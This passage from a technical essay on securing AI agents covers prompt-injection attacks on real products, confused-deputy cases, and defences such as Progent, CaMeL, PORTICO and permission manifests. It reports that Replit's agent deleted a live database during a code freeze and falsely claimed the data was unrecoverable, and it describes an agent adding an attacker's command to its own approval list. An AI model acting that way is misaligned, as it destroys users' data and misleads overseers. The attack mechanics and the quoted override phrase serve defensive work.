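The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The directory also contained the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

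Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the user's permission to write the debugging output and the company's permission to write the statistics, but it couldn't specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files and users sometimes had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

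Hardy's solution was the older kind of capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits access to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no token for that file, and so could not give the compiler one.

An agent with legitimate access can also be a confused deputy. The company gives the maintenance agent its authority through the tracker token, but the agent may take directions from any text it reads. A stranger commenting in the repository can name an issue for the agent to delete with its own permissions, much as the Tymshare user named the billing file. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, describes the problem as an authorized agent being put to a use that was not intended.

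*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the agent may access a resource but the user who gave the command may not. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salary and gets an answer because the agent can read the personnel database. The system can check the employee's own permissions before it answers. That check doesn't help when a hidden instruction tells an administrator's agent to delete issues, because the administrator is allowed to delete them. The harness would need to trace the tool call to the text that led to it, and it has no reliable way to do that.

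Hardy's solution also only partly helps agents. If the tracker token covers a single project, the agent cannot use it on another, even if a hidden instruction tells it to. Within that project, however, the model chooses each action based on everything in its message list, whereas Hardy's compiler would have used each token for one fixed purpose.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes eleven attacks on real agents and records which of five security principles each one violated. Three of the principles, least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance, are familiar from the 1970s. The fourth, secure information flow, means keeping sensitive data out of untrusted places. The fifth is that designers should allow for human mistakes, such as approving a request without understanding it.

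The paper marks the violations in a table and also explains them case by case. The two don't quite agree.

| Principle | Attacks marked in the table | Attacks according to the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Allowing for human mistakes | 2 | 1 |

The seventh violation of least privilege is an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, in which planted instructions persisted in the app's memory and sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. According to the description, the attack worked because the app could contact any server, but the table leaves that box blank. The other differences between the descriptions and the table concern Cursor and ChatGPT's browser agent, Operator, and don't change the overall conclusion.

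Information flow appears in all eleven cases partly because the paper applies the term broadly. The paper's definition concerns sensitive data getting out, but it says Devin's exposed server violated the principle because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown source. It also counts an attack on the coding agent Amp that ran unauthorised code on the developer's machine, though the description mentions no leak. A category that includes both incoming instructions and outgoing data will fit almost any prompt injection, which makes its presence in every case less surprising.

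The selection is narrow too. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security blog, Embrace the Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. The blog's author, Johann Rehberger, looks for attacks that succeed, so the sample can't show how common such attacks are or which weakness is most common among agents in general. The paper doesn't repeat the attacks with its recommended defences in place. The cases do show that attacks of this kind have worked against products from several major companies, often by using access the agent already had.

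The recommended defences are a better guide to where to enforce limits. The paper gives one for each of nine cases, and an operating system could enforce at least three: read-only settings for Amp, file access limited to the current project for Cursor, and a block on secret files and unknown servers for another attack on Devin.

Several of the others require software that interprets content. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak private email through a link in its answer, and the paper's remedy includes checking answers for hidden data. Copilot runs as an online service, so a sandbox on the user's computer would not have prevented this.

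### The Replit database deletion

All eleven cases involve an outside attacker, but an agent can do the same kind of damage without one. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app it was helping to build. The app belonged to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that it erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

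According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had repeatedly been told to leave the code alone, including in eleven warnings in capital letters. But these instructions were only text in the agent's message list, and no software enforced them. Replit apps used the same database for development and for live customers, so the connection the agent needed also let it delete customer data. A sandbox that allowed this connection would have allowed the deletion.

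The agent also told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it. The agent later said it had panicked, but that statement is also generated text and shouldn't count as evidence of why it deleted the database.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the production database indirectly, because if it removes a column from the development database, the production database loses that column when the user publishes the app. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

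Unlike the freeze, this fix doesn't depend on the model obeying.

### Why rules on tool calls also fail alone

Despite these cases, an operator can't rely mainly on controlling tool calls and treat the sandbox as a minor precaution when a permitted tool can run arbitrary code.

When the maintenance agent runs its test command, the harness approves that one call but can't control what the tests do next. Zou and colleagues object to products with the same limitation, which check a tool's parameters but can't restrict the processes it starts.

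Inspecting commands more closely helps only in simple cases. Claude Code once allowed a network diagnostic command to run without approval, and a researcher showed that a hidden instruction could make the agent leak secrets with it. Developers can remove a command like that from the approved list, but they can't easily remove a compiler or a test runner, because the agent needs it. What these tools do depends on the files they read, and no general method can determine everything a program will do by reading its code. An agent can also write a script with a permitted editing tool and then run it with a permitted test command, and each call will pass its own check.

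Third-party skills create a similar problem. A skill is a package of instructions that extends an agent, and Pirch and colleagues note that it can include its own programs. The model decides at runtime which tools to call, so the same skill may produce different calls in different contexts. An operator who approves a skill after reading its instructions therefore can't be sure which calls it will produce.

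The agent, or code it runs, may also change the rules that limit it. Amp kept its list of automatically approved commands in a settings file that the agent could edit. Prompt injection could lead the agent to add an attacker's command to the list, which Amp would then run without asking, even though the approval check was working correctly. A read-only mount prevents this, as it does for Codex's `.codex` directory.

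*AgenticOS* instead removes general-purpose tools. Its agents can only request named operations, such as fetching a document or sending a message, which the system carries out for them. They can't start programs or open sockets. Zhao and colleagues warn that if these operations are too flexible, an agent could combine them into a general-purpose system again. The design would suit an assistant that sends invitations, but the maintenance agent has to run a project's tests, which can contain any code.

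### Would narrow credentials be enough?

A sceptic might accept all this and still see no need for rules in the harness. If the tracker token only allows creating issues in one project, the tracker will reject any request to delete or export data. A mistake in the harness can't override that restriction or the sandbox that protects the local machine.

The database cases support this reply. Replit's main fix was to take away the agent's ability to change production data. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that the company had created for managing web domains. According to the founder's account, quoted in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), the company didn't know that the token could also delete storage. Either a token limited to domains or a file rule that kept the token away from the agent would have prevented the deletion.

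But the reply depends on what permissions the service offers, which operators can't always choose. It also moves the application-level limit to the service rather than removing it. The tracker can refuse to delete an issue because, like the harness but unlike the kernel, it can identify the request as a deletion of an issue. A permission check at the tracker is harder to bypass than one in the harness, but it has access to less of the agent's work, so it leaves some questions open.

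| What the kernel cannot judge | What a create-only token prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Deletion and export | Any number of new issues |
| Arguments | Issues in other projects | Any title and description |
| Order of calls | Nothing | An issue written just after the agent reads a secret |
| Source of the data | Nothing | A password copied from test output |
| Whose instruction it is | Nothing | An issue that a hostile comment requested |
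| Effects on other machines | Loss of existing issues | Emails or automatic jobs that a new issue triggers |

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes permissions that narrow as one agent passes work to another, and finds that they can prevent several kinds of misuse, including sending data to an unauthorised outside destination. But it also proves that a monitor must take into account the content or amount of data to prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe.

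If an agent is allowed to open issues in a public project's tracker, a monitor that ignores content and quantity cannot distinguish an issue containing a password from an ordinary bug report. It must allow both or refuse both, and refusing both would stop the agent from doing its job. The Cowork data leak also went through a permitted destination. *DelegateGuard* concludes that systems need to combine narrow permissions with content monitoring and rules about which secrets an agent may release.

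An easier precaution, also based on the proof, is to have the maintenance agent open issues only in a private project. Outsiders then can't read them, so one of the two conditions for the leak no longer holds. Employees with access to the project could still see the password.

Some agents need only one of the two layers. A program that does calculations in a sandbox with no network connection and no secrets needs no rules about remote operations. The scheduling assistant described earlier relies mainly on its account's permissions. An agent needs both layers if it runs code and has authority over something outside the sandbox.

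The maintenance agent runs tests and files bug reports, and the model can copy text from one to the other. A password that a test prints can therefore end up in a bug report, even if the kernel and the tracker both enforce their rules correctly. If the operator can't keep the password away from the tests, the harness has to check the bug report before sending it.

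## Writing limits on tool calls and data flows

Besides checking bug reports for passwords, the harness can limit how many reports the maintenance agent files, which project they go to, and what must happen before the agent files one. Engineers write such limits at several levels of detail, from a list of available tools to rules on where each piece of data may go. More detailed rules can prevent more harm, but they take longer to write and are more likely to block legitimate work.

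### From a list of tools to rules on data

The simplest limit is to withhold a tool from the model. To withhold `delete_issue`, for example, the harness leaves it out of the tool descriptions it gives the model and refuses any call to it. The refusal matters because the model might learn the tool's name from a web page. Rules should identify the server as well as the tool, because a malicious server can offer a tool with the same name as a legitimate one (Acharya and Gupta, 2026, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*).

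For the tools that remain, a rule can allow a call, block it, or pause it until a person decides. If the agent runs unattended, the rule should block any call it would otherwise pause. Several rules may match the same call, so the order in which they are checked matters. Progent, a rule system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), checks the rules that forbid a call first, then the rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule matches.

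Rules about whole tools are too coarse for many jobs. Shi and colleagues tested a defence that removed unneeded tools but ignored arguments. It either blocked a tool that the task required or left the tool open to any use. A rule on arguments can require an exact value, a number within a range, or text that matches a pattern. Exact values are safer than patterns. JSON Schema, the format Progent uses, matches a pattern anywhere in the text unless the author marks where the match must start and end, so the pattern `MAINT` would also accept a project called `MAINT-PUBLIC`.

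The harness has to remember earlier calls to enforce a rule about their order. Acharya and Gupta propose a table that specifies, for each pair of tools, whether one may run after the other in the same session. Such a table could stop an agent from reading a file and then sending an email. It would stop the email even if the file was harmless, because the table doesn't take the calls' arguments into account.

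Permissions should expire and apply only to the project they were meant for. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes what happens to a permanent approval in Codex. Codex saves the beginning of the approved command as an "allow" rule, but not the task, the project or the reason. A later session loads the rule and runs any matching command without asking, even in a different project.

The most detailed rules cover data flows. The harness labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the call's destination. These rules are hard to use in an ordinary agent, because once a secret enters the model's context, everything the model writes afterwards must carry the secret's label.

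| Limit | Rule for the maintenance agent | What checks it | What else must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available tools | No `delete_issue` | Harness or MCP server | Identification of the server |
| Allow, ask or deny | Allow `create_issue` | Harness | The person who answers, if there is one |
| Arguments | Project must be `MAINT` | Harness, MCP server or decrypting proxy | The tool's handling of its arguments |
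| Order | Open an issue only after a failed test | Harness | The record of earlier calls |
| Lifetime | 30 minutes or the end of the run | Harness, and the tracker for its token | The clock and the signal that ends the run |
| Data | No secrets in a description | Harness | The labels or the secret scanner |

### A manifest for the maintenance agent

A manifest collects these rules in one file that software can read. The one below lets the maintenance agent create issues and comment on them in one project. The names and numbers are invented.

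```yaml
identity: maintenance-agent
version: 3
server:
  name: tracker-mcp
  version: 2.4.1
  definitions_hash: "<fingerprint of the approved tool definitions>"
operations:
  create_issue:
    scope: write
    parameters:
      project: {type: string, const: MAINT}
      title: {type: string, maxLength: 120, check: secret_scan}
      description: {type: string, maxLength: 4000, check: secret_scan}
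    requires: failed_test
    max_calls: 5
  add_comment:
    scope: write
    parameters:
      project: {type: string, const: MAINT}
      issue: {type: integer, in: issues_opened_by_this_agent}
      text: {type: string, maxLength: 4000, check: secret_scan}
    max_calls: 10
forbid: [delete_issue, export_project]
default: deny
lifetime: {minutes: 30, ends_with: run}
signature: {signer: platform-team, value: "<signature>"}
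```

The `identity` and `version` fields specify the agent the rules apply to and the edition in force. The `server` field identifies the approved tracker software. Acharya and Gupta suggest computing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each tool's definition when a person approves it and comparing it before every call. This catches a server that changes its tool descriptions after approval, but not new code behind an unchanged description, which they list as an open problem, so the company should run its own fixed copy of the server.

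The agent may comment only on issues it opened. The harness keeps a list of their numbers, so the agent needs no permission to read the tracker, where a stranger's comment could contain instructions. The tracker token needs permission to create issues and comment on them. If the token allows comments on every issue in the project, only the harness prevents the agent from commenting on issues it didn't open.

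The default already blocks deletion and export. Forbidding them by name still helps if someone later combines this manifest with a broader one, provided prohibitions override permissions. The secret scan can look for common key formats and for passwords the company has on record. It will probably miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, or one the model has rewritten with spaces between the letters.

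The signature shows that the platform team approved this exact text, but not that the rules are sensible. The harness should verify the signature with a key that no sandboxed command can change.

Acharya and Gupta give a formal definition of permission to use one tool:

c = (tool, parameters, scope, lifetime, signature)

This is a capability in the older security sense, an unforgeable token of authority. The parameters are the arguments the holder may use. The scope is read, write or execute, and the signature ties the capability to its issuer. The harness makes four checks before each call.

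1. The agent holds a valid capability for the tool. The maintenance agent has none for `delete_issue`, so a deletion fails here.
2. The arguments are within the permitted parameters. An issue for another project fails.
3. The operation is within the scope. A read-only capability can't authorise a new issue.
4. The capability has not expired. A call after 31 minutes fails.

The scope is a coarse limit. Creating and deleting an issue are both writes, so the tool name and parameters have to distinguish them. The definition also doesn't specify which agent holds the capability, so a stolen copy might work for another agent until it expires. Keeping capabilities in the harness, out of the model's reach, reduces this risk. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented their design, so its practical value is unproven.

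### Progent: rules that change during a task

The maintenance agent can use the same manifest every day because its job doesn't change. Progent is for agents that receive a different task each time. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more, while ordinary software checks every tool call against them.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice.

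1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding three tools, which read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages.
3. An SMT solver, a program that tests logical formulas, compares the old and new policies. The new one allows more calls, so it needs approval.
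4. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model limits Slack messages to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
5. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this misleads the model into proposing the `send_email` tool, the solver detects an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

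Progent automatically accepts a new policy only if the current policy already allows every tool call that the new one allows. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval. The solver that compares the policies doesn't check whether either one suits the task.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents completed about as many tasks as without Progent, but give those results only in charts.

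In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rates depended on the policies that GPT-4o wrote. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time with only the initial policy and no updates. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so review need not take much time.

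Progent doesn't prevent harm from calls that the task allows. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel, because booking a hotel is part of the user's task. For the same reason, Progent alone would not prevent the maintenance agent from putting a password in a permitted issue.

An organisation can also write a fixed policy that Progent checks before the task policy. The paper states that the combination never allows more than the fixed policy does, but the algorithm it gives does not support this. Any call the fixed policy doesn't mention passes to the task policy, which may allow it. An organisation that wants to rule out deletion therefore has to forbid it explicitly in the fixed policy.

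### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two models so that hostile text cannot add a tool call. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls. For the maintenance agent, the program might be:

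```python
log = run_tests()
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the failed tests", log)
create_issue("MAINT", "Test failure", summary)
```

The planning model finishes writing the program before the tests run and never receives the log. If a hostile test prints an instruction to export a project, the instruction may distort the summary, but the program still contains no export call.

Separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. Before every tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. For example, a policy might deny a call to create an issue containing data from the test log if some project members aren't allowed to read that log.

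These labels still might not catch the password. If the whole log has one label, the policy applies the same rule to a summary whether or not it contains the password. An engineer would have to label the password separately before it entered the log, or rely on the secret scan.

A program can also leak information through the branches it takes. Suppose it opens an issue titled "A" if the log contains a certain word and "B" if it doesn't. Neither title comes from the log, but anyone who sees the title can learn whether the log contains the word. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels that follow only data are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values affected by such branches, but the paper does not test it.

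In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. One of the researchers also worked on the original CaMeL. The team adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. They switched off the data policies, so this result measures only how well CaMeL protects the plan.

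CaMeL's benefit varied widely between models. For GPT-4.1, it cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might.

All the remaining attacks exploited the handover between agents. One agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another, and the second agent's planning model treated that text as a trusted request. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached, after which no attack succeeded. Any system that passes work between agents needs a similar separation, because labels don't help if the next agent discards them.

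CaMeL lowered the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, which is harder than reading the output and then deciding what to do. The researchers had already added descriptions of the output format to every tool to make this possible.

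Data policies can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, using the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent completed 49 tasks, and the policies blocked at least 17. They didn't run the same tasks without CaMeL, so the experiment can't show how many of the other failures CaMeL caused.

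*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the models can't solve a task whose steps are in untrusted data, such as "Do what Alice's email says." Progent can handle this task by asking for approval after the agent reads the email, but the approver then has to judge whether Alice's instructions are safe.

A plan written in advance makes rules about order easier to check. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which translates the plan into a model of its possible steps and checks the model against rules in temporal logic before any tool runs. A rule for the maintenance agent could be AG(create_issue ⇒ failed_test), which means that on every path, at every step, the agent opens an issue only if a test has failed. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns an example of a faulty path and prompts the planning model to repair the plan.

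CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a security-team scenario, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the result shows what the added logic can do but is little evidence of how often agents need it.

### Permissions that end with a subtask

A coding agent may need a file for ten minutes but keep access to it for hours. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes a monitor called PORTICO that withdraws access when the reason for it ends. A contract for each task lists the files and tools available at the start, the extra permissions the agent may request, the events that end each one, and the actions that are always forbidden.

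In the main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and then has to extend the change to `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and operation. Once the test passes, PORTICO removes the handle from the model's tool list and rejects any attempt to reuse it. PORTICO also denies a request for unrelated packaging notes because no rule in the contract allows it.

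The model can't extend a permission by claiming that the work is unfinished. Only trusted events count, such as the result of a test that PORTICO ran itself or a decision by an authenticated person. If an agent makes several calls at once, the system must recheck the handle immediately before each action, or a call could use a permission that has just ended.

The experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B and counted forbidden actions, not successful attacks. In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, an agent with full access broke the contract in every run. A fixed list of permitted tools and paths reduced this to 82% of runs, and a basic sandbox reduced it to 86%. With PORTICO, the agent broke the contract in none of 85 runs. The same contract determined which actions PORTICO blocked and which actions counted as violations, so this result mainly shows that the monitor worked as written.

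Santos-Grueiro also compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. After the permitted work had ended, the agent could still reread the file in all ten runs of that version and in none with PORTICO. In six other cases, scored separately, an old permission allowed a forbidden write in all six without withdrawal and in none with it. These tests isolate the effect of withdrawing access, but they don't show how often agents try to reuse old permissions in normal work, because the tests were designed to attempt it.

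On tasks that needed temporary access, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, while the fixed list and the sandbox each completed 180. Without the ability to request extra access, PORTICO completed only 21% of runs. In additional tests on real Python projects, it completed 31 of 42 runs, compared with all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to restore it, and some models didn't request it again.

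Hiding expired permissions from the model did not reliably reduce forbidden attempts. In one set of tests, PORTICO, which hides them, blocked 67 attempts, while a version that enforced the same rules but kept all the options visible blocked 84. In another set, PORTICO blocked 48 and the other version blocked 39. The check at the time of the call, rather than the hiding, prevents the action.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers and found that research on agent security covers revocation weakly, so there is little other evidence to compare with these results. The maintenance agent finishes within minutes and can use one expiry time for all its permissions. PORTICO's approach is more useful for an agent that works for hours on a large codebase.

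| | Progent | CaMeL | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Tools and arguments | The plan and the movement of data | How long access lasts |
| Tests | AgentDojo and ASB, mainly with GPT-4o | Multi-agent AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, five models | Coding scenarios, mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B |
| Harm without it | Attacks succeed 39.9% and 70.3% of the time | Attacks succeed 12.9% of the time | Forbidden actions in every run with full access |
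| Harm with it | 1.0% and 3.9% | 0.2% | None in 85 runs |
| Tasks completed | About as many as before | 21.6 points fewer on AssetOpsBench | 161 of 185, compared with 180 under a fixed list or sandbox |

The tests used different models, tasks and measures of harm, so these figures can't be used to rank the three designs. The designs address different problems, and an agent could use more than one.

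### Who writes the policy

Android apps are a precedent for leaving permissions to developers. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compared the permissions that 940 apps requested with the system functions their code used. About a third requested more than they needed. The researchers found evidence that developers tried to request only the necessary permissions but sometimes failed because of poor documentation.

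An operator should therefore treat a tool author's manifest as a request and compare it with what the tool does. An MCP server's code is fixed, like an app's, so software such as AgentBound can generate a manifest from it.

This comparison doesn't work for the agent itself, which has no fixed task. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can define an agent's acceptable behaviour precisely enough before deployment, because that behaviour depends on requests, tool results and memory that don't exist yet. A policy broad enough for every task would permit most attacks, while one written for a single task would block the others.

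Progent writes a new policy for each task. On AgentDojo, the initial policies alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, which suggests that a model can often predict which tools a task needs. The model makes this prediction before reading any untrusted text, so an attacker who controls only web pages or emails can't influence it.

But software will enforce a policy even when the policy is wrong. When Santos-Grueiro tried faulty contracts, overly narrow ones blocked necessary work, and overly broad ones exposed more from the start. If a contract named the wrong extra resource, PORTICO granted access to it.

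Models make similar mistakes when they write policies. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Handwritten policies that used this knowledge reduced successful attacks to zero. Manual policies can also fail, however. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on its rules being correct and complete, and that mistakes in them are easy to make.

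Responsibility for writing limits can be divided according to who has the relevant information. The tool's author declares what the tool can do, and the operator forbids actions that no task should involve, such as deleting a production database. A model can write narrower rules for each task, and a person approves any new permission. To make a useful decision, the person needs to see the specific permission, such as "send email to this address".

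Even after a colleague reviews the maintenance agent's manifest, the policy can become wrong without anyone editing it. If an administrator makes the `MAINT` project public, every call will still pass the manifest's checks, but strangers will be able to read the test output in each issue. The program that starts the agent should confirm that the project is still private before every run.

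## Turning a manifest into sandbox rules

A signed manifest is only a text file, so the program that starts the maintenance agent has to turn the agent's manifest into rules that other software can enforce. The kernel can enforce rules about resources, such as files and network connections. Rules about operations, such as creating an issue in `MAINT`, need a gateway, a program that receives every tool call before the MCP server does and refuses calls that break a rule.

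### Three approvals for one call

The user may have agreed to less than the manifest requests, and the organisation may forbid something that both of them allow. A call should go ahead only if the manifest, the user's consent and the organisation's policy all permit it. Zou and colleagues write a rule of this kind for AgentKernel, their proposed operating system for agents:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

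The effective permissions, S_eff, are the intersection (∩) of three sets: what the developer declares, what the operator grants, and what the system permits in the current context. A permission takes effect only if it appears in all three. If the system took their union instead, a permission in any one set would take effect even if it was missing from the other two.

For example, the maintenance agent's manifest allows it to post comments. If the engineer who installs the agent approves it only for opening new issues, or company policy bars agents from commenting, the gateway refuses every comment. Nobody is present during a run, so the engineer has to give consent in advance.

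An intersection works only if each policy denies whatever it doesn't mention. Neither Progent nor Claude Code follows this rule. Progent lets the task policy decide on calls that its fixed policy doesn't mention, and Claude Code adds together lists of writable paths from different sources. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a safer arrangement for a coding agent called Pi. The company's installer sets up a list of forbidden commands, and a project can have its own. Pi's extension reads deny rules from both lists, so a project can add restrictions to the company's.

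Intersecting permissions works less well for a chain of tools. Zou and colleagues also intersect the permissions of skills that work together in one workflow. If one skill may only read files and another may only send messages, the intersection is empty and the workflow can do neither. It is more practical to give each tool its own permissions and sandbox, and have the gateway control the data that passes between them.

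### Where the gateway runs

Organisations can decide whether to allow a call in one place and enforce that decision in another. *SMCP* (2026) proposes a more secure version of the protocol in which a central policy engine decides whether to allow each call, and the agents and tool services enforce its decision. Each request includes a reference to the organisation's policy. Administrators have only one policy to update, but every agent depends on the engine, so a tool service that can't reach it should refuse the call.

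The gateway should run as a separate process from the harness, under its own user account. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied did not separate their access checks in this way from the code that handled hostile text. The gateway should also start the MCP server itself and keep the only pipe to it, because otherwise an attacker who takes over the harness could write to the server directly.

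The order of the checks affects how often people have to review requests. *From Translation to Superset* (2026), about a coding agent rewritten in Python, describes three stages for every tool call: a policy check, then an approval check, then execution in the sandbox. A person therefore sees only requests that the policy hasn't ruled out, and the sandbox still restricts whatever the person approves.

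Simple checks take very little time. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts each tool call through six checks and reports that comparing the call with the tool's declared input format takes 0.10 microseconds and looking up the rate limit takes 0.02 microseconds. Another check searches the arguments for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". An attacker can evade it by rewording the phrase, so it is much weaker than an exact rule about which project the agent may use.

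### Compiling the maintenance agent's manifest

The manifest in the previous section describes operations in detail but says almost nothing about resources. It identifies the approved tracker software without listing the files the server reads or the host it contacts. Nobody can build a sandbox from that, so the manifest needs another block:

```yaml
resources:
  read: [/opt/tracker-mcp]
  write: {path: /tmp, size_mb: 64}
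  environment: {TRACKER_TOKEN: proxy-managed}
  connect: [tracker.example.com:443]
  other_programs: none
```

The first path holds the company's fixed copy of the server, together with the language runtime it needs. The token variable contains only the proxy's placeholder.

This table goes through the manifest from top to bottom, with the new block after the `server` field. "No" in the last column means no kernel rule can express that line.

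| Manifest line | Sandbox or proxy rule | Gateway rule | Can the kernel enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `identity`, `version` | Run the server under its own account | Load this agent's rules and log the version | Partly: it keeps accounts apart |
| `server` name and version | Mount the company's copy read-only | Start only that copy | Partly: it prevents changes to the copy |
| `definitions_hash` | None | Compare the tool definitions before each call | No |
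| `read` | Read-only mount of `/opt/tracker-mcp` | None | Yes |
| `write` | Private 64 MB filesystem in memory | None | Yes |
| `environment` | Clear inherited variables, then set the placeholder | None | Partly: it hides other processes' variables |
| `connect` | Empty network namespace; the proxy permits one host and port | None | Partly: it blocks other routes, but the proxy checks the name |
| `other_programs` | No shell in the directory tree; no programs run from `/tmp` | None | Partly: the server's own runtime can still run scripts |
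| `scope` | None | Check that the tool is registered as a write operation | No |
| `project`, `title`, `description`, `text` | None | Check values and lengths, and scan text for secrets | No |
| `issue` | None | Check the number against issues this agent opened | No |
| `requires: failed_test` | None | Check the record of the last test run | No |
| `max_calls` | None | Count the calls | No |
| `forbid` | None | Refuse `delete_issue` and `export_project` | No |
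| `default: deny` | Start with no files, variables or network | Refuse unlisted tools | For resources only |
| `lifetime` | Kill the server's processes; the proxy drops the token | Refuse later calls | Partly: it kills processes on request |
| `signature` | Verify before creating the sandbox | Verify before loading the rules | No |

The kernel has no equivalent for any line under `operations`. A control group can count processes but not tracker issues, and a mount can make a directory read-only but not a tracker project.

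The gateway also has a limitation, because it checks the model's calls to the server but not what the server does with them. A faulty or malicious server could receive an approved call to create an issue and send the tracker a deletion request instead. The kernel would let that request through to the proxy because it is bound for the permitted host. The maintenance agent's proxy already decrypts this traffic, so it should also accept only requests that create an issue or add a comment in `MAINT`. A token without delete permission provides the same protection at the tracker.

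The program that starts the agent verifies the signature, combines the manifest with the consent and the company's policy, and generates both sets of rules from the result. It connects the harness only after the sandbox, the proxy and the gateway are all running. If any of them fails to start, the run should stop.

### AgentBound's permission vocabulary

The maintenance agent is an invented example, but researchers have built and tested software that does part of this job. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) limits MCP servers with a manifest modelled on Android's permissions and a program that runs each server in a Docker container.

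The team searched published work on what agents do and found 16 kinds of use, from software development to robotics. They matched each one to Android permissions, compared the result with the permission system in macOS, and removed or merged entries that made no sense on a desktop computer. They also added permissions for environment variables, processes and the clipboard. The final vocabulary has 18 entries in five groups.

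| Group | Permissions | Enforcement in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete | Docker mounts |
| System | Read variables, set variables, run commands, manage processes | Variables set in the container |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth | Firewall rules for outgoing connections |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture | No detailed control; mounting a device gives full access to it |
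| Other | Location, notifications, reading the clipboard, writing to it | None yet; would need a trusted helper program |

The vocabulary distinguishes writing from deleting, but an ordinary Docker mount is either read-only or read-write, so a server that can write can usually delete too. The vocabulary also has no entry for operations on a remote service. The manifest for the maintenance agent's MCP server would list outgoing connections and environment variables, and it would be the same whether the server only creates issues or deletes them.

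### From general to concrete permissions

An AgentBound manifest is a JSON file with a short description of the server and a list of general permissions, such as "read files". The server's developer distributes the manifest with the code. These permissions set an upper limit, and the user then makes them specific.

Bühler and colleagues use an agent that writes documentation for a code repository. The agent has one server for files and another for fetching web pages.

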